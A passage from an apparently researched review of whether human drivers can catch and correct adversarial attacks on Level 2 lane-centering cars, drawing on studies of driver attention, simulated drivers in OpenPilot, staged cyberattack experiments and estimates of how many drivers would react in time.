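Much of the change seems to happen immediately, too quickly for fatigue to explain it. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports data from 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Their glances downwards and to the centre stack (the screen and controls in the middle of the dashboard) increased right after they engaged Autopilot. The proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%, although Autopilot requires hands on the wheel.

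Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical highway driving. Off-road glances were longer while Autopilot was on. The most frequent were glances down or to the centre stack that were unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds, a length associated with a higher crash risk in earlier research. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between off-road glances.

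All 290 occasions ended with the driver choosing to take over. Drivers who are about to take over may already be more involved in the driving than usual, so the figures could understate how much they look away at other times.

Another study of Tesla owners, which the Department for Transport summarises, found that drivers had their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. This sounds more reassuring, but the two results are compatible, because a driver can look at the road most of the time and still take some long glances elsewhere. Both the share of time spent looking at the road and the length of the glances away affect what happens in an attack.

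If the 89% is typical, the driver is looking away at the start of about one attack in nine. How long the driver then keeps looking away depends heavily on the longest glances, because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long glance than a short one. If $L$ is the length of an off-road glance and $E$ stands for an average over all such glances, the average time left in a glance already under way is

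$$R = \frac{E[L^2]}{2\,E[L]}$$

Suppose 78% of off-road glances last one second and 22% last three. The average glance is then 1.44 seconds, but the long ones take up 46% of the time spent looking away, and $R$ is 0.96 seconds. That is longer than the 0.78 seconds a driver has to start correcting a car that leaves its highway lane at the steering limits, and it covers only the time until the driver looks up. The real delay may be shorter, since a driver looking at a screen can still feel the car move.

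Looking away matters less against the strongest attacks, because most attentive drivers would react too late anyway. It matters more when an attack takes two or three seconds to push the car out of its lane. Most drivers who are watching would correct that in time, but an extra second of delay could make them too late. Because a patch stays on the road, someone who is looking away will probably drive over it eventually.

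It also matters what drivers are looking at. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, gave people a surprise test on the billboards they had passed in a simulator. Participants had looked at the billboards more when the automation was on, and were more likely to recognise them afterwards. A driver looking at a billboard still has the lane at the edge of their view, unlike a driver looking at a phone in their lap.

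The worst behaviour in these studies was on a test track. In the first of three experiments, Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 30 of the company's employees supervise a car for half an hour while it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. For the median driver, 11.3% of off-road glances lasted more than two seconds and 1.3% more than four. But 11 of the 30 looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at least once, and the longest lapse was 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the test ended with a stationary object in the lane.

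The experiment encouraged people to stop paying attention. The researchers called the vehicle a self-driving car, told participants to keep their hands off the wheel, and used a track with no other traffic. The results are good evidence of how half an hour of nearly perfect steering can affect the attention of people who have little reason to worry, but they don't represent a typical motorway trip. In the next experiment, which added attention reminders and fuller instructions, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

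### Hands on the wheel or in the lap

Averages are especially misleading for how much drivers keep their hands on the wheel. For *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), researchers from Virginia Tech had 96 people drive a modified Infiniti for about 45 minutes on public roads in Virginia and then on a test track. They coded short samples of video, mostly 15 seconds long. In most samples, the driver either held the wheel throughout or didn't touch it at all. Drivers with their hands in their laps need an extra 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to reach the wheel, so an average in effect combines two groups with different chances of correcting an attack.

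Russell and colleagues also told some drivers that the car's steering was highly capable and others that it was limited, regardless of which was true. On public roads, drivers led to expect high capability had about three times the odds of driving mostly hands-free, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). The car's actual capability had no detectable effect.

Manufacturers rely on the driver, but their own advertising helps to set drivers' expectations. Warnings don't always prevent misunderstandings. In a survey of Tesla owners and non-owners that the Department for Transport cites, about 20% wrongly believed that drivers could take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was active, although the car displays a message to keep them on it.

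### How drivers change over weeks

Experiments that last an afternoon can't show how drivers behave once the novelty wears off. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with no experience of Level 2 systems a car to commute in for six to eight weeks. Each person drove one of five models from Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and Cadillac while cameras recorded them. On one random day each week, the researchers told them to leave the automation off.

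Drivers texted more and showed more signs of fatigue when they used the automation than when they chose to steer by hand. But these differences disappeared when Strayer and colleagues compared automated driving with the weekly control days. Of the extra activities they measured, only listening to the radio was more common with automation than in either kind of manual driving.

The likely explanation is selection. Drivers used the automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder, and they might also be more likely to pick up a phone on easy roads, whether or not the car is steering. Easy roads may therefore account for some of the behaviour that earlier field studies linked to automation. One such study, by Virginia Tech and summarised by the Department for Transport, found that experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something else while the system was on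 as when they drove manually.

This helps the makers if the question is whether lane centering causes distraction. It helps them less with the override argument, which depends on how attentive the driver is, whatever the reason. A driver who texts while lane centering is on isn't supervising it, even if the same person would have texted while steering by hand.

Drivers also grew more relaxed with time. They used their smartphones more as the weeks passed, with or without automation, and the cars' warnings about hands off the wheel or eyes off the road became more frequent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar change in a four-week trial published in 2021. Volunteers who drove a Volvo with lane centering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning.

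Strayer and colleagues also tested their drivers on the highway before and after the six to eight weeks of commuting. In the first behavioural tests, people seemed to pay more attention to their surroundings with automation than without it. By the second tests, attention with automation had fallen significantly on the simpler of two stretches of highway. Recordings of brain activity showed no loss of attention. The researchers conclude that participants tended to stay engaged, but the fall on the simpler stretch matters most here because people use lane centering most on easy roads.

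A bad experience can reverse some of this. Halfway through the track session, the car surprised the Virginia Tech drivers by leaving its lane or coming up suddenly behind a slow vehicle. Afterwards they spent about three percentage points less of their time looking away, and their odds of driving mostly hands-free halved, but their trust in the steering did not measurably fall. Owners may therefore supervise a car better if it makes a mistake every week than if it hasn't made one in a year.

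### Evidence that drivers stay alert

The best-known evidence that drivers do stay attentive enough to take over comes from Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, who studied Tesla owners in everyday driving and published *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* in 2019. They proposed judging drivers by "functional vigilance", meaning whether people take over when they need to, rather than by where they look at every moment. They thought the owners did well by that standard because the owners kept taking control in tricky situations.

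The standard is sensible for ordinary driving. A driver who reads a message on an empty, straight road and looks up before the junction may be supervising quite well. The AAA study is consistent with this, since its drivers also used the automation less as conditions got harder.

But drivers who manage their attention this way rely on dangerous roads looking difficult. A dirty patch on a straight, quiet highway doesn't make the road look difficult, and the surveys of still pictures suggest that few people would recognise one as a threat. Counting takeovers is also a limited measure, because it mostly captures problems that drivers noticed.

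In other studies, drivers were as engaged with Level 2 automation as when driving manually. The Department for Transport's review of 59 studies cites several of these, all conducted on real roads with people who had never used the system before. Studies that found less engagement included simulator work and people with more experience, and relied on drivers' reports about themselves. Real danger probably keeps drivers more alert than a simulator can, and so does novelty, but the novelty has worn off after a year of ownership.

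Contrary to the makers' position, the review found that drivers using Level 2 systems were usually less attentive and monitored the road less than manual drivers. In a Swedish motorway study, automation made drivers sleepier mainly at night, when they were already tired, and had little or no effect by day. In another study, 1% of users admitted to sleeping at least occasionally while the system was on.

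### Hands-free systems

fka's studies for the German car industry found that drivers using a hands-free system with a camera watched the road at least as well as hands-on drivers. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* also reports that hands-free driving did not impair visual attention, but it describes the same industry-funded project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

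In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using a hands-free system began to respond to hazards significantly later than manual drivers, and were closer to a collision when they did. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard fully developed. Because the study compared hands-free driving with manual driving, the delay could come from the automation as a whole rather than from taking hands off the wheel. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* refers to "clear evidence" that hands-free Level 2 driving makes people pay less attention to the centre of the road and glance less often at safety-critical areas.

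A more useful comparison comes from a French simulator study in the Department for Transport's review. Renault employees who drove hands-free felt less attentive and less in control than those who drove hands-on, responded later and strayed further into other lanes. These results may differ from the German ones because of the camera. Monitoring the driver's eyes replaces the check that is lost when people can take their hands off the wheel.

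Drivers taking over from a hands-free system can look away from the road as they do so. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer) studies 14 drivers whose system sometimes switched itself off. The 2023 journal version reports that drivers then looked at the road for shorter periods and often glanced back and forth between the road and the instrument display, probably to find out what had happened. A driver who felt an attack start to pull the car off course might make the same check. The display would probably show lane centering working normally, and the check would use up much of the available time.

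### Watching the road and still not acting

In their other two experiments, Victor and colleagues found that drivers can fail even while they are looking at the road. They gave 76 more Volvo employees written instructions or classroom training on the car's limits, including that it would not detect objects on the road. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road. After the car had driven almost perfectly for half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car standing in the lane about three seconds ahead. The drivers could already have seen the object from a bend several seconds earlier.

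The test car did not brake or steer to avoid the object, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it. Holding the wheel didn't help. In the last experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were free to take them off. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel before the collision.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed videos of the same 76 people to see when each acted. In the last experiment, the median driver in the hands-on group began to steer 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, and the median driver in the other group 1.58 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel and nearly half never began to steer.

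Drivers who trusted the car were more likely to crash. Of the 46 who reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. Pipkorn and colleagues asked about trust only after the event, so the crash itself may have influenced the answers. But the drivers' explanations fit the pattern. One was about to steer but held back because they thought the car would avoid the bag.

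This problem differs from distraction, where drivers lack information they could get by looking up. The Volvo drivers had the information but wrongly predicted what the car would do. An eye-tracking camera would have rated them as good supervisors until impact. Most of them had sat through a classroom lesson on the car's limitations, but they seem to have learned more from half an hour of the car driving well, so better instructions don't look like a full solution either.

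The Virginia Tech study found the same tendency when the steering went wrong. For some of its 96 drivers, the surprise was a lane departure. A safety driver in the back seat used a hidden steering wheel to steer the car over the right-hand lane marking, with no alert. For the others, the surprise was the slow vehicle. In 13 cases the driver had not reacted when the experimenters intervened after six seconds. Russell and colleagues don't separate these cases by event, and many participants were texting or watching a video because the experiment required it. But according to the researchers, nearly all the people who failed to react in the usual way were paying attention and monitoring how the car would respond. Some said they wanted to "see what the car would do".

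Drivers may respond better to a steering attack than to an object in the lane, because a car that steers off a straight road makes a visible mistake, while one that fails to avoid a garbage bag just keeps driving as before. The Virginia Tech drivers dealt with the lane departure in about half the time they needed for the slow vehicle. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver holding the wheel might counter-steer by reflex if the car abruptly steered the wrong way. The BMW drivers, who all corrected their drifts on a real highway, seem to have reacted similarly even with their hands off the wheel.

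The evidence is less clear for a gentle drift. Halfway through one of the Volvo experiments, the car drifted slowly into the lane to its left, and six of the 16 drivers never steered it back. It returned by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. With only 16 drivers, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths, and nobody had an urgent reason to act on an empty test track. Still, these drivers had read that they must intervene whenever necessary. Fifteen minutes later, after the drift had shown that the car could make mistakes, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

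Weaker attacks may therefore be harder to correct than their timing suggests. They leave the driver more time, but a slow sideways movement is easier to mistake for an intended manoeuvre. That mistake could become more common as Level 2 cars begin to change lanes and overtake without the driver's approval, since drivers will then see legitimate sideways movements every day. The Department for Transport's review warns policymakers against relying too heavily on existing Level 2 research for such systems, because these systems raise their own problems of attention and of how driver and car work together.

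## Tests that combine an attack with a driver

Most studies either attack lane detection or measure how quickly drivers react. Sato and colleagues used an attack but only assumed how the driver would react, while BMW tested real drivers but moved the car with a switch instead of an attack. A few studies combine an attack with a driver. Some simulate both, and others stage a cyberattack on people in a driving simulator or a real vehicle.

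### A simulated driver in a misdirected car

The most relevant simulation is by Chen and colleagues. They connected OpenPilot 0.9.7 to a driving simulator and had the car cruise at 50 mph (about 80 km/h) towards slower traffic on a dry highway. They tested six traffic situations, such as a lead car that brakes or a car in the next lane that cuts in, at two starting distances. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 120 runs per type of attack.

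While the car crossed the imaginary patch, the researchers altered the network's output by what they call a 3% deviation in the desired curvature, equivalent to as much as 10° of steering angle. Presumably they don't mean 3% of the correct curvature, because on a straight road that would be zero. In a typical car at 50 mph, turning the steering wheel by 10° accelerates the car sideways at about 2.2 m/s², nearly three quarters of the usual cap. At that acceleration, a car in the middle of a highway lane would reach the line in about one second.

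With no safeguards, every run ended with the car leaving its lane or colliding with a vehicle beside it. Chen and colleagues then added a simulated driver and left the other safeguards off. If a lane departure warning sounds, or the car comes within 0.5 metres of a lane line, this driver waits a fixed time, then steers back to the middle of the lane. The driver also brakes, after the same delay, for hazards such as a car too close ahead.

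| Driver's delay | Lane accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% |

The prevention rate rises twice as the delay gets longer, although reacting later shouldn't help. Chance can explain both rises, which are only 2.3 and 4.2 percentage points. With 120 runs, the standard error is about 4.6 points for a rate near 50% and about 6.5 points for the difference between two such rates. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 120 runs repeat only 12 set-ups.

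The fall of almost 22 points between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds is much harder to explain by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that drivers do better with reaction times below two seconds, but most of the improvement comes below 1.5 seconds.

### Why slow simulated drivers still prevented accidents

A driver with a 3.5-second delay prevented 40% of the accidents. This is odd because the car travels 78 metres in that time and, by the estimate above, should have left its lane within the first 25 metres.

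Braking accounts for some of this. At a delay of 2.5 seconds, the driver prevented 48.3% of the accidents but steered in only 41.7% of the runs. Something other than the driver's steering therefore prevented an accident in at least 6.7% of runs, most likely braking, which the driver did in 30% of runs. In another test, Chen and colleagues attacked the lane and the measured distance to the car ahead at the same time. The driver braked in 64% of those runs and prevented 69% of the accidents, a larger share than under the lane attack alone. On an empty road, which Sato and colleagues assumed, there would be no car ahead to brake for.

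The rule that triggers the driver's response may also have helped. Even without an attack, OpenPilot came within 0.5 metres of a lane line in four of the six traffic situations, and within 7 centimetres in one of them. That is close enough to start the driver's reaction delay, so in some runs the driver may already have been about to correct the steering when the car reached the patch.

The rule puts the driver at a disadvantage in other ways. A car that starts in the middle of a highway lane has to move 23.5 centimetres before it is within 0.5 metres of the line, which takes about 0.66 seconds at the ISO steering limits. The fastest simulated driver, with a 1.0-second delay, therefore starts steering about 1.7 seconds after the car begins to move sideways. The slowest of BMW's real drivers took 1.435 seconds from the same moment.

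That makes the 77.5% success rate even more surprising. Either the simulated cars usually took longer than a second to leave their lanes, or the driver had often begun to react before the patch. Chen and colleagues don't report how long uncorrected cars took to leave their lanes, so it's hard to tell which.

### What a fixed delay leaves out

Real drivers' reaction times vary. If the deadline is two seconds and every driver is modeled with a fixed delay of 2.5 seconds, all of them fail, but a group of real drivers who average 2.5 seconds would include some who succeed.

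The delay also stays the same however sharply the car turns, whereas the Leeds drivers reacted sooner to more severe failures. The simulation leaves out the trust that the Volvo drivers had in the car, and its driver never waits to see what the car will do. After the delay, the simulated driver steers back to the middle of the lane, whereas some of BMW's drivers overcorrected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed rules may not represent human behaviour in an emergency, and they plan to model drivers in more detail.

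Chen and colleagues also tested slippery roads, in runs that combined the driver with automatic braking and limits on the car's commands. Halving the road's grip, as heavy rain might, barely changed the share of lane accidents prevented. Cutting grip by 75%, to represent ice, reduced that share from 47% to 18%.

### A simulated driver who notices the wrong thing

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, gave their simulated driver the same 2.5-second delay, but this driver prevented none of the hazards caused by steering alone. In their attack, malicious software inside the car rewrote the commands to the accelerator, brakes and steering rather than misleading the camera. Unlike a patch on the road, the software could also wait for a bad moment, and it steered left or right only when the car was already within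 10 centimetres of that edge of its lane.

The simulated driver noticed any anomaly that lasted a hundredth of a second, which a human driver couldn't do. The attack also stopped as soon as the driver acted. When the attacker's commands exceeded OpenPilot's limits, the driver prevented 83% of the hazards from unwanted acceleration, which took more than three seconds to develop. Steering took the car out of its lane in an average of 1.1 seconds to the left and 1.6 seconds to the right, so a driver who always waits 2.5 seconds can't prevent it.

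A different driver delay could have changed the result. The slowest of BMW's drivers would have acted before the average time at which the car left its lane to the right, though perhaps too late to keep it in the lane. According to Zhou and colleagues, OpenPilot's design gives the driver one second before a wrong steering command takes the car significantly off its path. If the car does go off its path that quickly, a driver model with a 2.5-second delay will respond too late to prevent it.

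In a further test, the malicious software kept its commands within OpenPilot's limits, and the simulated driver prevented only one hazard in 1,440 attacks. This is weaker evidence against human override than it seems. Unless an alarm sounds, the simulated driver responds only to commands beyond those limits and to a car well above its set speed, so by definition it usually cannot notice an attack that stays within the limits.

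The unwanted braking shows how unrealistic the simulated driver is. The car could brake for no reason at up to 3.5 m/s², more than a third of the acceleration due to gravity, and the hazard took 2.8 seconds to develop. The simulated driver had time to respond but never did, because the braking command was within the program's limits. A real driver would feel the car slow down. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such attacks evade detection by the driver, but their test shows only that the attacks stayed within those limits.

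Both teams used OpenPilot and a 2.5-second driver delay, but the driver in one test prevented about half of the lane accidents, while the driver in the other prevented no steering hazards. The results differ because the tests differ in when the attack begins, what starts the driver's delay and whether braking can also save the car. Neither result can be used to estimate how often real drivers would succeed.

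### People who faced staged cyberattacks

Experiments with real people avoid these modelling problems, but most of them test attacks that don't touch the steering.

The test closest in setting is a Colorado State University thesis by Aliebrahimi (2022), *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*. Twenty people supervised a simulated Level 2 car at 55 mph, without knowing the study was about cyberattacks. Each took four drives of about four minutes, in random order, with a different attack near the end of each. The attacks were a bright light that blocked the view through the windscreen, stickers that kept the car from recognising a stop sign, an instrument panel that repeatedly went black, and traffic lights at a junction that changed every two seconds.

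| Attack | Noticed it | Stopped the car |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Instrument panel | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Aliebrahimi treated a complete stop as the safest response, which is debatable when only the instrument panel has failed. The responses to the bright light are more worrying. Seven people noticed the light and let the car drive on, although they could not see the road and the car would hit a pedestrian unless someone stopped it. Like the Volvo drivers, they seem to have trusted the car to handle the situation.

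The stop sign result was more encouraging, because three people who hadn't noticed the stickers still stopped when they saw that the car wasn't going to. A driver can defeat an attack without recognising it, and that also applies to a patch on the road. But none of the four attacks moved the car sideways, so the study doesn't show how quickly drivers would have corrected the steering.

One test that moved the car sideways comes from a series of simulator studies at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The series began with Zhang, Petit and Roberts (2019), *A Simulator Study on Drivers’ Response and Perception Towards Vehicle Cyberattacks*, which had ten participants. The participants responded differently to each attack, and acted appropriately when an attack caused something they could clearly see and hear.

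*How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, by Parker, Zhang and colleagues, describes the main experiment, which had 32 drivers aged 18 to 26. The drivers first heard a false siren, then saw false warning lights on the dashboard. Finally, an experimenter took over the car and repeatedly moved it from the left lane to the right. Twenty-five drivers responded to the lane changes with large steering movements. These included ten of the 16 who had taken a short training course on cyberattacks and 15 of the 16 who had not. The course taught drivers to slow down and pull over, which may explain the difference, but Parker and colleagues found no statistically reliable effect of the training on steering.

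This attack is relevant to steering, but only partly to lane centering. The participants were driving the car themselves, so they had no automation to trust and did not need to work out whether a manoeuvre was deliberate. They had also been through two other attacks in the previous few minutes.

Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, measured speed, hard braking and precautions such as checking the mirrors, but they don't report a steering reaction time either. They report that the experimenter's interference lasted two to four seconds, and that drivers slowed from about 39 mph to between 24 and 29 mph afterwards.

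Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*, report a "time to first reaction" for the same 32 people. It came 16 to 19 seconds later in the lane-change drive than in the other two. But in the lane-change drive they counted only pulling over as a reaction, whereas in the others a glance at a mirror was enough. A driver who steered back within half a second but pulled over after 20 seconds would be recorded as first reacting at 20 seconds.

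*Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, a paper listed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reports a test on real roads. Fifty people drove a medium-sized truck whose instrument cluster was attacked at the same place on the route. Those who knew nothing in advance took an average of 30.29 seconds to react, compared with 16.12 seconds for those who knew that an attack was possible and 7.53 seconds for those who also knew what to do about it.

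In a thesis on the same experiment, *Factors influencing driver response toward an instrument cluster cyberattack*, Lanigan (2025) adds that only 9% of ordinary drivers in the uninformed group stopped, compared with 83% of professional drivers. The results are good evidence that preparation helps people decide to stop. They have almost no bearing on a steering attack, because a driver whose car is leaving its lane can't safely think for half a minute, as a driver who loses the instruments can.

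The same is true of *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes*, in which 37 people saw a ransom demand on the car's central screen during automated driving. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, is closer to the problem, testing how well drivers controlled the car when attacks occurred during automated driving. Drivers trained to handle cyberattacks kept steadier control than those given a placebo course. Training may therefore help drivers with the later part of a takeover, but only if they take control before the car hits something.

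### How many drivers would correct the car in time

BMW's tests with triggered drifts are still the best evidence of how quickly attentive drivers correct a car that steers itself off course. Their reaction times ranged from 0.417 to 1.435 seconds. When a car steers at the ISO limits, the driver has about 0.58 seconds to keep it in its lane on a narrow local road and 0.78 seconds on a highway. A rough estimate of whether drivers can take over in time has to combine these deadlines with BMW's reaction times.

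To turn this into a share of drivers, let $D$ be the deadline and $q$ the share of drivers who are inattentive when the attack begins. If $A(D)$ is the share of attentive drivers who start steering by the deadline, and $I(D)$ the share of inattentive drivers who do, the share who correct the car in time is

$$P = (1-q)\,A(D) + q\,I(D)$$

The estimate needs five assumptions:

1. The car starts in the middle of its lane and steers as hard as the ISO limits allow, with a steady build-up.
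2. The driver's correction takes full effect at once and pushes the car back at 3 m/s².
3. Attentive drivers' reaction times are spread evenly between BMW's fastest and slowest. This is a guess about the shape of the distribution.
4. 11% of drivers are inattentive, because one group of Tesla owners had their eyes off the road for 11% of the time.
5. Inattentive drivers never correct the car in time.

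On the highway, the share of attentive drivers who succeed is

$$A(0.78) = \frac{0.78 - 0.417}{1.435 - 0.417} \approx 0.36$$

Multiplying by 0.89 to allow for the inattentive drivers gives about 32%. On the local road, the corresponding figures are 16% and 14%.

BMW's drivers may have been unusually quick because half of their drifts came with a warning. The table therefore repeats the calculation with the slower times from the crosswind study (mean 1.27 seconds, standard deviation 0.61). These times are assumed to follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow reactions. The table also includes a more pessimistic case in which 30% of drivers, an illustrative figure rather than a measured one, fail because they are inattentive or watch the car without acting. The last column uses the 1.41-second deadline for avoiding a barrier behind a three-metre highway shoulder.

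| Reaction times and share inattentive | Stay in lane, local road | Stay in lane, highway | Avoid barrier behind shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW range, none | 16% | 36% | 98% |
| BMW range, 11% | 14% | 32% | 87% |
| BMW range, 30% | 11% | 25% | 68% |
| Crosswind study, none | 7% | 20% | 68% |
| Crosswind study, 11% | 6% | 18% | 60% |
| Crosswind study, 30% | 5% | 14% | 47% |

Most drivers fail to keep the car in its lane under every set of assumptions, even if all are attentive. Inattention makes little difference on the highway, where it lowers the BMW-based estimate of the share who react in time from 36% to 32%. The time the correction takes to build up matters more. If it takes 0.3 seconds, the highway deadline falls to 0.64 seconds, and only 22% of attentive drivers meet it, down from 36%.

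The driver's attention matters much more when the shoulder is wide. With BMW's times, nearly all attentive drivers would avoid the barrier, so almost every failure would come from the 11% who were looking away. The fifth assumption is too pessimistic here, because someone who looks up after half a second could still steer back in time.

The guess about reaction times could be wrong in either direction. BMW's fastest and slowest times don't show where most of the drivers fell, and if their times clustered around 0.8 seconds, about half of drivers, rather than 36%, would keep the car in its highway lane. People also react faster when a failure is more severe or something solid is close, which would raise the percentages. But BMW's drivers had some reason to expect a second drift, and drivers who don't expect one would probably react more slowly, which would lower the percentages.

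Even the more favourable figures imply a substantial risk of a crash if a patch stays on the road. If 87% of drivers avoid the barrier and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of the first ten susceptible cars hits it is about 75%.

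## What warnings and driver monitoring add

The estimates so far do not account for the collision warnings, automatic braking and driver monitoring found in real cars. These systems could alert the driver once an attack has begun, or make the driver more likely to be watching the road beforehand.

### What the Camry's safety features did

Sato and colleagues fed false lanes to a Toyota Camry with its other safety features on, and it hit cardboard boxes in all ten trials. OpenPilot supplied the lane departure warning and adaptive cruise control, while Toyota's own equipment supplied the forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

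The lane departure warning never sounded, because it relies on the same lane detection as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. At 45 km/h, the car was then less than six metres from the boxes. Even the fastest of BMW's drivers, who took 0.417 seconds to begin steering, would have had almost no time to change the car's path.

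The automatic brakes never acted. Sato and colleagues found a likely reason in the owner's manual. The brakes come on only when a collision is extremely likely. This prevents needless sudden stops, but it works badly for a car that has been steered off course, because the obstacle stands beside the lane and the car doesn't appear to be heading for it until the last moment.

Ten trials with one car are too few to show how often automatic braking would help. Even with no successes in ten trials, the true success rate could be as high as about one in four. Cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so the brakes might have responded sooner to a truck.

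### Braking for the car ahead

Automatic braking did better in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. Without a driver intervening, it prevented about 40% of the lane accidents, although it was not designed to keep a car in its lane. The simulated car was closing on slower traffic, and in some runs the system braked for the vehicle ahead and stopped the car before it left its lane.

The simulated system also braked much more readily than the Camry's. It applied 90% of full braking once the time to collision, in seconds, fell below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At 50 mph that threshold is 5.9 seconds, so a car closing at 20 mph would brake hard while still 53 metres away. Few drivers would tolerate such early braking in ordinary traffic, and a production system would probably prevent fewer lane accidents.

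Adding automatic braking to a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds made little difference. The driver alone prevented 48% of lane accidents, and the combinations prevented 47% to 53%. If the two safeguards had worked independently, together they would have prevented nearly 70%. They probably prevented accidents in many of the same runs, because the simulated driver also braked for the car ahead.

Chen and colleagues tested automatic braking against attacks that falsified both the lane and the distance to the car ahead. The braking relied on the falsified distance in some tests and on a separate, trustworthy sensor in others.

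| Safeguards in use | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and braking, falsified distance | 50% |
| Driver, command limits and braking, separate sensor | 52% |
| Braking alone, falsified distance | 26% |
| Braking alone, separate sensor | 42% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall from 69% to about 50% mainly to their program letting automatic braking override the driver, who was better at preventing lane accidents. That can't be the whole explanation, because the runs that combined the driver with braking also included a copy of the panda's limits on OpenPilot's commands. With those limits and no automatic braking, the driver prevented only 38%, so adding braking raised the rate.

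The paper doesn't explain why the command limits did so much harm. The simulation may have applied them to the driver's braking as well, which the panda in a real car doesn't do. Automatic brakes could still interfere with a driver who is trying to steer, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

### How much an alert speeds up the driver

The clearest evidence that alerts help comes from test-track experiments for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) had 56 people supervise a prototype Level 2 car for three one-hour sessions. An experimenter made the car drift out of its lane while the driver was busy with another task, such as writing an email.

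Some drivers got a visual alert and a vibrating seat as the car began to drift. They took an average of 2.4 seconds to regain control, and the experimenter had to tell only one of the 54 to take over. The experimenter had to tell 23 of the 49 drivers who got no alert. The other 26 took 4.4 seconds on average, which understates the delay without an alert because it excludes those 23.

The kind of alert matters a great deal, and a light is a poor way to alert a driver who is looking at a phone. In another of the experiments, 25 drivers regained control in 1.3 seconds when a light came with a vibrating seat, and in 4.8 seconds with a light alone. Drivers responded to a red light in 2.9 seconds and a yellow one in 6.3, and some missed the yellow one.

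All these drivers were distracted, so much of the benefit came from making them look up. But a warning also helped the attentive drivers tested by Witt and colleagues. The true benefit may be larger than measured, because the silent drift always came second, when drivers had some practice. On the other hand, drivers whose first drift came with an alarm may have waited for an alarm the second time, which would inflate the measured benefit.

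### What an attack detector would have to achieve

An alert needs something to trigger it, and during an attack the car's own lane detection can't be relied on for that. Suppose an independent detector warns the driver at time $w$, counted from the car's first sideways movement. If the driver needs $RT$ seconds to respond and must begin correcting by the deadline $D$, the warning has to come by

$$w \le D - RT$$

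In the experiments by Blanco and colleagues, the fastest average response was 1.2 seconds, when the light and seat vibration came on at the start of an unexpected drift. A driver has 0.78 seconds to keep a car in its highway lane at the ISO steering limits, so the warning must come 0.42 seconds before the drift starts, or about 13 metres earlier at 108 km/h. To avoid a barrier behind a three-metre shoulder, the warning could come 0.21 seconds after the drift starts, which is about four camera frames. Because 1.2 seconds is an average, many drivers would respond too late even if the warning came at these times.

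To keep the car in its lane, then, the detector has to recognise the attack before it affects the car. This is possible in principle, since the patch is visible to the camera before the car reaches it. But a detector reliable enough to do this would be better used to stop the car from following the false lane than to sound an alarm and wait for the driver.

Building such a detector is hard. Sato and colleagues tried five general-purpose defences that alter the camera image before the network processes it, including compression, blurring and added noise. When the settings were mild enough not to harm normal driving, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. They also considered comparing the detected lane with a second source. Lidar, which scans the road with lasers, can pick out lane lines by their reflections, but it cost at least $4,000 per unit at the time. A detailed map would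 be more practical, but errors in satellite positioning and ordinary lane detection would make the map and the detected lane disagree even without an attack. The later check against an online map had this problem, raising false alarms in 12% of normal driving.

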